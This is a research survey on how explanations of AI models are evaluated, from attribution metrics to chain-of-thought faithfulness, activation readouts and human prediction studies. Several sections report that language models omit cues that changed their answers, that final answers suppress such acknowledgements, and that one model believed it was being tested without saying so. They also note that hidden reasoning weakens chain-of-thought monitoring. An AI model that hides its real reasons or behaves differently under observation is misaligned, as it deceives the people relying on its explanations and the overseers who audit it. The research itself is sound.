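Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and between networks, as long as the type of data stayed the same. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network. This seems to conflict with the low correlations that Duan and colleagues found, but Klein and colleagues mostly compared ranks averaged over many metrics, which smooths out individual changes. Their larger set of methods also included some that did badly almost everywhere, which probably made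 the rankings more stable.

Rankings did not carry over between types of data. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th out of 17 methods on images but 6th out of 14 on point clouds.

Schiller and colleagues ranked uncertainty attribution methods separately on each case and correlated the rankings. With a deletion test, the average correlation was 0.85 on the wine data and 0.26 on the digits, so a metric that ranks methods consistently on one dataset may not do so on another.

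Metrics can also agree closely because they share a flaw. The three complexity metrics in Klein and colleagues' benchmark almost never disagreed. All three treat each pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region. Klein and colleagues suspect that people would find the compact region easier to understand, and they advise caution with the results.

### Telling the causes apart

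| Cause of the disagreement | What a tester would observe |
|---|---|
| The metrics test different claims | On a reference model, each metric gives its best score to the correct explanation for its own claim, and the rankings still differ |
| A metric is not valid | On a reference model, the metric scores a wrong explanation above the correct one for its own claim |
| Noise | Rankings change with new random seeds or new inputs, and settle as the tester averages over more of them |
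| Settings | A ranking changes with the reference input or the number of removed features, and changes in the same way on every rerun |

Noise limits how strongly two metrics can correlate. A metric's reliability is its correlation with itself when the measurement is repeated. In classical test theory, the highest expected correlation between two metrics is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both have a reliability of 0.4, they will correlate at only about 0.4 even if they measure exactly the same thing. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report each metric's reliability.

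Noise does not explain every result. Tomsett and colleagues' averages over 10,000 images had very narrow confidence intervals, so the reversal between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first was not due to sampling. Noise is also unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreements Duan and colleagues found, at least for the one network whose rankings they checked during training, because those rankings stayed steady. Noise probably matters more for rankings on individual images. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, alpha for removing the most important pixels first fell from 0.37 to 0.13, again excluding the edge filter.

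The ranking also depends heavily on the metric's settings. Barr and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a spam filter and scored it with the prediction gap. When they disturbed up to 11 features, the best reference input was a set of emails from the opposite class. From 12 to 41 features, a sample of the training data was best, and above 41, the median of each feature was best. Under one kind of noise, random numbers scored better than one of the real explanations.

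Two of the studies give direct evidence of poor validity. Barr and colleagues started with correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between cases, making the set steadily worse. Only the ablation curve ranked the sets in the correct order. The prediction gap did not, and bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half the explanations were assigned to the wrong case. Bottleneck distance also gives better scores to explanations that resemble the other candidates, so if most candidates are bad, it will probably select a bad one. Its disagreement with the perturbation metrics is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness.

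The edge filter's success in Tomsett and colleagues' study has a similar explanation. The filter gives low importance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP scored poorly for a different reason. Their negative values mark pixels as evidence against the predicted class, and the test removed those pixels first. Removing such evidence should raise the model's confidence, but confidence was already above 0.99 for 59% of the images, so the test could not measure much of an increase. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 0.8 or lower, both methods did better than a random order.

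Other disagreements probably arise because the metrics test different claims. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the effect, ranked third on images in Klein and colleagues' benchmark when the metric also removed patches. It ranked between 12th and 16th on three metrics that add or remove small groups of pixels. Klein and colleagues describe this as a bias towards methods that resemble the metric. Another reading is that occlusion correctly measures the effect of patches and was never suited to measuring the effect of pixels. Removing the most important pixels first also tests a different claim from removing the least important first, as the three-feature example showed.

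### What averaging hides

Many researchers respond by averaging the ranks from several metrics. For the orders a, b, c, d and c, a, d, b, the average rank is 1.5 for a and 2 for c, so a wins. Adding two more metrics that work like the second one and give the same order changes the averages to 1.75 for a and 1.5 for c, so c wins, although the new metrics add no new information. In practice, Klein and colleagues found that metrics that remove or restore pixels step by step tend to give similar rankings, while the rankings from ROAD, which fills in removed pixels more realistically, correlated negatively with theirs.

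Two methods can also have similar average ranks but perform very differently on individual metrics. In Klein and colleagues' results for images, gradient times input had an average rank of 7.1 across the 11 faithfulness metrics, and LRP Attention, a method for transformers, had 7.5. But LRP Attention came first on three of the metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the ranks next to the average. It is 3.9 for gradient times input and 6.0 for LRP Attention.

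Duan and colleagues combine their 26 test cases into a leaderboard. For each pair of methods, they calculate how often one beats the other, convert the result to log-odds, and then look for scores whose differences match these values. Gradient times input leads with 2.32, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 2.07. If the logarithm is natural, that difference corresponds to Gradient times input winning about 56% of the cases, or 14 or 15 out of 26, which is little better than chance.

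### Choosing which metrics to keep

Reporting each metric separately avoids these problems, and Tomsett, Klein, Schiller and their colleagues all recommend using several. But a table with 11 columns doesn't show which explanation is best overall, and almost any developer can find a column that looks good, so readers need to know which claim each metric tests.

A bank could instead choose metrics by purpose, an approach that follows from Shanklin and colleagues' account of faithfulness. If its letters tell applicants that correcting certain records would lower their risk, it needs a test that changes those records and checks whether their risk scores fall. Choosing by purpose settles disagreements between metrics that test different claims, but a metric can test the right claim and still be noisy or invalid. The bank also has to state the purpose before it sees any scores.

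A bank could also drop metrics that fail a reliability test. Klotz and colleagues propose testing metrics with MetaQuantus and using the most reliable ones to choose an explanation method. Robustness is easier to measure consistently than faithfulness, so comparing all types of metric together would favour robustness metrics for that reason alone. The bank should therefore compare only metrics that test the same claim.

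Known-answer tests are better evidence of validity, but they can be too easy or too narrow. Barr and colleagues' shuffled explanations belonged to the wrong cases, so passing their test does not show that the ablation curve can tell a good explanation from a slightly better one. The prediction gap failed at the noise level and number of features they used, but it might have passed with other settings.

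These responses work best in combination. The bank would state its claim, keep the metrics that test it, and drop any that fail on a reference model similar to its own. It could then reasonably average the rest, because they would all estimate the same quantity.

### Picking the metric that favours one's own method

Dembinsky and colleagues' 41 groups of metrics give developers many options. Suppose a new explanation method is as good as each of three rivals, and its developer tries ten unrelated metrics. The chance that it comes first on at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. With three metrics, the chance is still 58%. Real metrics are often related, which lowers these figures, but developers can also vary each metric's settings.

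Which methods are compared, and under what conditions, also matters. Expected Gradients was among the best methods in Klein and colleagues' benchmark, but none of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had included it. Duan and colleagues listed 15 earlier papers that used widely varying datasets and networks. Only three of those papers had examined whether their rankings were consistent.

Honest researchers face a milder version of the problem. Klein and colleagues adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely distinguished the explanation methods. They did this before looking at any rankings, so they could not favour a particular method. But settings chosen to spread the scores apart may make the methods look more different than they are.

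A developer can also build the metric into the explanation method, for example by training a network to produce heatmaps that minimize deletion area. This is legitimate when the metric tests exactly what the explanation is supposed to show. If a letter is supposed to name the two corrections that would lower the risk most, searching every pair of features for the largest drop in risk is the right way to choose them.

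Training a network to improve a score is risky when the score is a proxy for something broader. The network may learn to highlight pixels that disrupt the model when blacked out, even if those pixels played no part in the original decision. Researchers have already produced misleadingly good scores with the explanations in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* and by blurring heatmaps before a ROAR test.

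Tomsett and colleagues advise metric designers to look for such tricks themselves. A developer who trains on one metric should test the result with a different kind of metric, a different filling and a reference model. Training on deletion and testing on insertion would not be enough, because both reward whatever moves the model's score on altered images. A bank buying an explanation tool should therefore ask which metrics the developers trained on, as well as which they reported.

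## Scoring what language models say about their own reasoning

A bank that uses a language model to assess loans can ask it to explain a decision. The explanation might read, "I refused because the applicant's debts are high for their income, although a steady job counted in their favour." The metrics described so far need a list of features or a number for each feature, so someone must first interpret this free text. It also contains causal claims, which may concern steps inside the model as well as features of the application. Because the model being tested writes the explanation, a tester who changes the application may also change the explanation they meant to check.

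Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model processes this text while producing the answer, so a tester can change the reasoning as well as the input.

### Planting a cue

One widely used test plants an influence on the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
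2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer.
4. Calculate the share of those cases in which the explanation acknowledges the cue.

Suppose a tester adds a cue to 100 questions and it changes 40 of the answers. If the explanations for 10 of those 40 answers mention the cue as a reason, the rate is 25%. With only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. The rate also depends on what the tester counts.

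| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that give the cue as a reason | 10/40 | 25% |
| Passing mentions too, if there are 14 of them | 24/40 | 60% |
| Only answers that the cue changed, if 8 would have changed anyway and none of those 8 explanations gives the cue as a reason | 10/32 | 31% |
| The same, if all 8 of those explanations give the cue as a reason | 2/32 | 6% |

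To estimate how many answers would have changed anyway, the tester can repeat the questions without the cue. If 8 of the 100 answers switch to the one the cue would have suggested, about 8 of the original 40 switches probably had nothing to do with the cue. The tester can't tell which 8, so the corrected rate could be from 6% to 31%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. A random change is then unlikely to produce the cued answer.

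If an explanation omits a cue that changed the answer, it has left out a cause. But an explanation that mentions the cue may be wrong about everything else, and the test covers only planted cues. The mortgage audit was a similar test, with the neighbourhood as the cue, although the models could not mention it using the nine reason codes.

### Rates for recent models

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Five kinds of written cue changed a model's answer in 10,276 cases. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

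The result depends heavily on which text counts as the explanation. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a simpler possibility is that final answers are short and rarely retrace the reasoning. Either way, a loan applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the cue.

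Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but Young later reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young gives three likely reasons for the gap: more explicit cues, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The newest models may write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that reading the chain of thought is less effective for catching problems with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings suggest that a good score on the written reasoning may now cover less of what the model does, though they are not rates of faithfulness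 and do not show that the written steps are false.

### When graders disagree about the same text

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases the search missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%.

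The table compares the last two graders. The keyword search is harder to interpret because its published rates for the separate cues average about 82%, which does not match the overall figure.

| Cue | Cases | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data about the question contains an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
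| The automatic marking system expects the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap between the two graders is largest for the professor cue, where Cohen's kappa was only 0.06 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Only the keywords-plus-panel grader accepted the explanation in 883 of these cases, and only Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in two.

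In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that it also arrived at B after careful analysis. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. But the model gave a different answer without the cue, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The stricter reading therefore seems better for testing faithfulness, while counting mentions shows whether a reader would at least learn that the cue was present.

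Young attributes the disagreement to these two definitions and not to measurement error, but the definitions cannot fully explain it. The panel and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same instructions, yet in 722 cases where the keyword search found nothing, the panel rejected an explanation that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted. Part of the reason may be that the panel received at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought.

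The choice of grader also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to show which grader was more accurate, and recommends publishing the grader's full instructions and reporting a range of scores from at least two graders.

Researchers still use different scoring rules. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a point for any explicit acknowledgement of the cue, while *CRoS* requires the text to acknowledge that the cue influenced the answer. In the invented example, the first rule gives a score of 60% and the second gives 25%.

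### Editing the written reasoning

Instead of changing the question, a tester can change the chain of thought and see whether the answer follows. Tamera Lanham and others proposed four such edits in 2023:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest again.
- Filler tokens replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as rows of dots.
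- Paraphrasing rewords the first part and lets the model continue from there.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, turned these yes-or-no tests into continuous scores:

Score = probability of the original answer with the original reasoning − its probability with the edited reasoning

If a model refuses a loan with probability 0.90 after its own reasoning and 0.85 when rows of dots replace that reasoning, the score is 0.05, so the reasoning made little difference. For the first three edits, a larger fall in probability counts as more faithful. For paraphrasing, a smaller fall counts as more faithful, because rewording should not matter if the model relies on the meaning of the text.

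A large fall shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text may still be incomplete. For example, an applicant's neighbourhood could determine which steps a model writes about the applicant's debts, and the model could then follow those steps without mentioning the neighbourhood.

A small fall is ambiguous. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research which found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. This reasoning would get a low score, but it could still be a true account of how the model reached the answer, just as a person can correctly explain a decision they have already made. The edits can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, which raises the same objection as covering photographs with grey squares.

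### Looking beyond the text

Martin Tutek and others developed a test that changes the model's parameters. The tester trains the model to forget the knowledge in one step of its reasoning, then asks the question again. If the answer changes, the model probably relied on that knowledge. The original score is 1 if the answer changes for at least one step, and 0 otherwise. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the share of steps for which the answer changes. If it changes for only one of four steps, the original score is 1 and the share is 0.25.

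This test comes closer to the model's own computation, but it covers only knowledge the explanation states. It would miss a neighbourhood effect the model never wrote down. It also works poorly for arithmetic and code, because making a model forget a number or an operator may damage unrelated calculations.

CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to measure how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the wording of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same proportions. Suppose debts, income and neighbourhood contributed 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to a refusal, but 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation. The similarity is 0.32, which suggests the explanation was based on different information from the decision.

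However, CC-SHAP does not check what the explanation means. The sentence "the neighbourhood played no part" could depend strongly on the neighbourhood data and still be false. The calculation is also so slow that Sun and colleagues used it only for evaluation, not to select training examples.

A related metric, Causal Faithfulness, checks whether a model's answer and its explanation have the same internal causes. It finds these causes by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid giving the model unfamiliar edited text.

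### Testing the metrics on edited models

Zaman and Srivastava tested the metrics on explanations they had constructed to be faithful or unfaithful. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, gives two copies of a model different false beliefs. For instance, one copy might treat Berlin as the capital of France and the other London. Both would answer no if asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

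A metric gets 1 point for each pair in which it scores the faithful explanation higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. Its diagnosticity is the average, so random scoring gives 0.5. The researchers used four tasks:

- **Fact-checking.** The model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" after an edit that makes her a researcher or a lawyer.
- **Analogy.** The model completes comparisons such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One copy can use the relation between a capital and its country, while the other can use only the relation between a city and its country.
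- **Counting.** The model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture, so the answer is still two.
- **Multi-step reasoning.** The model combines several facts, one of which the researchers have changed without changing the answer.

The table shows diagnosticity for two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. Simulatability here means how much an explanation helps a smaller language model predict the output.

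| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
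| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models, but on multi-step reasoning it ranked the wrong explanation higher in roughly a third or more of the pairs. Much of its success came from using continuous scores. On fact-checking with Qwen, the yes-or-no version scored exactly 0.50, because it rarely gives different scores to two explanations that lead to the same answer.

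The analogy results deserve less weight. To check their edits, the researchers tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each model than the unfaithful one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the models' knowledge of famous capitals conflicted with the edits.

The main results also use explanations that the researchers supplied, and edits that put the new fact in the prompt instead of the model's parameters. Explanations written by the model gave somewhat lower scores, but the difference was not significant.

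The filler tokens metric may succeed for a simpler reason. Rows of dots look much the same whichever explanation they replace, so the metric mostly gives higher scores to explanations that make the answer more probable, as those that agree with the edited fact tend to do. It may therefore detect whether an explanation fits the model's beliefs rather than whether those beliefs caused the answer.

Causal Diagnosticity can also assess only metrics that can score an externally supplied explanation. This excludes tests that change the input and ask the model to generate a new explanation.

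Researchers can also produce unfaithful explanations without editing a model. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) does this first by giving the model the correct answer and asking for convincing reasoning that leads to it. The second method adds a hint to a question the model had got wrong, and keeps the cases where the model switches to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. The study concludes that metrics fail to detect unfaithfulness where models are wrong. If so, a metric's success on explanations produced on request may not predict how well it catches the errors that matter most to a bank.

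### Does a gain on one metric carry over to others?

If the metrics measured the same property, training a model on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues built a framework called FaithMATE to test this on three models with four to eight billion parameters, using science questions (OpenBookQA) and logic questions (LogiQA).

In one study, researchers generated several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measured how scores on the other metrics changed.

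| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four text edits | Another text edit, science questions | 45 of 72 |
| One of the four text edits | Another text edit, logic questions | 51 of 72 |
| One of the four text edits | Forgetting test | 40 of 48 |
| Forgetting test | Text edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If the metrics were unrelated, about half the cases would improve by chance. With the text edits, more than half improved, but far fewer than if the metrics were interchangeable. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the paraphrasing score is higher when the answer stays the same after the text changes, while scores for the other three edits are higher when the answer changes.

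They recommend the forgetting test as the more reliable training target. The counts support this only weakly, since 40 of 48 is 83% and 47 of 55 is 85%, and the second count leaves out one model's imitation training on the logic questions. Their better evidence is that training on the other tests improved results on the forgetting test by uneven amounts. On the logic questions, training on filler tokens achieved about 79% of the improvement from training directly on the forgetting test, but training on early answering achieved only 23%.

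In one example, a model was asked for a good way to improve health. It chose a spa trip, but its reasoning said that the benefits might not amount to better health. After the training, it chose the same answer and linked the trip to a supplied fact about rest. The new reasoning supports the answer better, but it may not describe the model's computation more accurately. Sun and colleagues accept that no metric can serve as a gold standard when the true reasoning is unknown, and say that they measured agreement between the metrics, not their validity. They left out cue tests because Young had found that graders disagreed.

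### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity into words instead of relying on what the model writes. As it works, a language model represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model to do this translation. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

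This gives every description an automatic score, but the score does not measure faithfulness directly. A description such as "a bank is writing a refusal letter" might contain enough information to rebuild the activation without including the reason for the refusal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, because training was otherwise unstable. That may encourage descriptions that sound like summaries.

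Testers therefore need other scores:

- **Informativeness.** They can check whether descriptions reveal facts that the model could infer from a conversation, such as a user's occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested.
- **Usefulness in an investigation.** On a benchmark where automated agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than those using the baseline methods.
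- **False statements.** Testers can compare claims about the input with the input itself. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions make claims that are verifiably false, and the rate does not fall with training.

A description can also be accurate only because the verbalizer guessed the text that the model is processing and restated it, in which case reading the text would have been just as good. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this with models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of a model have different secret words but receive the same message. If the description of each version's activity during that message names the right word, the information cannot have come from the message.

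This still does not show where other descriptions come from. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model it describes, so it has much of the same knowledge and may fill gaps with its own guesses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that its experiments do not distinguish those guesses from information in the activations.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions have already helped Anthropic diagnose safety problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey's December 2026 update describes a growing need to improve and evaluate techniques that inspect activations, as well as to deploy them.

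A description of a model's activity can suggest what to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. If a description of a credit model's activity mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood, a bank could test this by changing the neighbourhood and running the application again.

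## Testing whether people can predict the model

Applicants and loan officers usually can't rerun a bank's model on altered applications, so they rely on the explanation to work out what the model would do. To test simulatability, researchers ask people to predict a model's outputs with and without explanations, and count the correct predictions.

This kind of test reflects both the faithfulness and the usefulness of an explanation. An explanation that misdescribes the model will often lead to wrong predictions, and one that nobody understands won't improve people's predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights, which describe the model perfectly but give a human reader almost no idea what it will do.

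### Forward and counterfactual tests

In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. For example, they might read that a model refused an applicant because of debts, and predict whether it would still refuse the applicant with half the debt. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual design to compare attributions put into words with language models' self-explanations.

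In either design, people can predict well for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

| What else could raise accuracy | Control |
|---|---|
| People learn the model's habits from the examples | Show the same examples without explanations for comparison |
| The explanation reveals the output | Test on new inputs, without explanations of those inputs |
| The model is usually right, so people just give the correct answer | Use equal numbers of cases where the model is right and wrong |
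| People skip the hard cases | Require an answer to every case |
| Extra material makes people pay more attention | Give one group uninformative explanations |
| People improve with practice | Use different people in each group |

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) was the first study to combine the controls for examples, revealed outputs, correct answers and skipped cases. In its counterfactual test, half of the altered inputs changed the model's output, so someone who always repeated the original output would be right only half the time. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) added uninformative explanations and separate groups.

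An explanation can reveal a model's output without describing the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a system that writes a full stop for every positive case and a comma for every negative one, so anyone who learned the code could predict its output perfectly.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a statistical correction for tests that show the explanation alongside the case. It separates explanations that reveal the output by themselves from those that don't, averages the gain in accuracy within each group, and weights the two groups equally. If 80 of 100 explanations reveal the output and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10, the overall gain is 22 points but the corrected gain is 10. *Evaluating Explanations* questions whether this averaging solves the problem, and withholds explanations during the test instead. That seems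 safer where it is possible, because the full-stop code would then be useless.

### Calculating the gain

Suppose people predict 60% of a model's decisions correctly without explanations and 72% with them.

Raw gain = 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points

Normalized gain = 0.12 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

The normalized gain means the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for self-explanations. Colin and colleagues instead divide the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them, which gives 1.20 here.

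| Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Raw gain | Normalized gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 12 points | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| 60% | 72% | 12 points | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points | 0.40 | 1.04 |

The last row has the best normalized gain and the worst ratio, so a report should always give both accuracies. The normalized gain is also less stable when the starting accuracy is high. A one-point error in the accuracy with explanations changes the normalized gain by 0.10 when the starting accuracy is 90%, but by only 0.025 when it is 60%.

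A normalized gain of 1 may be impossible to achieve, because some models answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who knew the language model Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could achieve a gain of only 0.78. The model's explanations produced a gain of 0.36.

The number of answers matters too. With 100 independent answers in each group, the 95% interval for the 12-point gain runs from about −1 to 25 points. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, which usually makes the correct interval wider.

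### What experiments with people have found

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and another used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again.

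The researchers tested LIME, three other methods and a combination of all four. Only two of 20 overlapping comparisons showed gains clearly above zero, and chance alone would be expected to produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points (95% interval about 2 to 20). A method that compares each input with a similar typical case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points (95% interval 1 to 18).

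One failure shows why an explanation must suit the question. The model rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and according to the explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. In the altered sentence, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and some other words changed too, and the model rated it negative. The students needed to know what the model would do without "bittersweet", and they couldn't work that out from knowing that the word was sufficient.

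The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

Colin and colleagues object that the students always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Practice would make the explanations look better than they were, so it can't explain why most of the gains were so small. The gains might have been small because students could not look back at the examples in the forward test and some found them hard to remember.

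Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and gave each of them one kind of explanation or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. They could consult the earlier examples throughout. In one task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In another, it sorted leaves by details that most people would not know. In the third, it often confused two kinds of fox.

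The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

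Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, raising average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. A heatmap suits that task because it can show that the model is using the snow. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not which features the model detected there. If the heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which ear shape the model associates with each. The highlighted regions did look more alike in the fox task than in the others, but three tasks are too few to confirm the explanation.

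The researchers also compared these results with the methods' deletion scores and found that methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. This suggests that deletion scores shouldn't be used to predict usefulness. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because it's doubtful that deletion scores measure faithfulness well.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied how much of the model people could see. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. In the main conditions, the formula used two or eight features, and participants saw either the formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for all the typical ones.

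In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula, probably because the detail overwhelmed them. A second experiment, with lower prices and new participants, had the same result. But even the two-feature formula did not help people use the model better. It did not make them follow the model's good predictions more closely, and people who could see a formula were worse at correcting a serious error.

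### Language models in place of people

Many researchers now use language models instead of people to make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions with five predictor models. This required 630,000 predictions with explanations and another 630,000 without, more than most laboratories could pay people to make. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for such tests, describes language models as an approximation that can show where studies with people would be worthwhile. Dembinsky and colleagues still regard evaluation by people as the gold standard for judging whether explanations help people.

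Chen and colleagues asked people and language models which answer to a new question an explanation implied, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On questions that required several facts, Cohen's kappa was 0.50 between two people and 0.49 between a person and GPT-4, but only 0.34 between a person and the older GPT-3. On a second task, judging which of two replies people would prefer, kappa was 0.27 between two people and 0.30 between a person and GPT-4.

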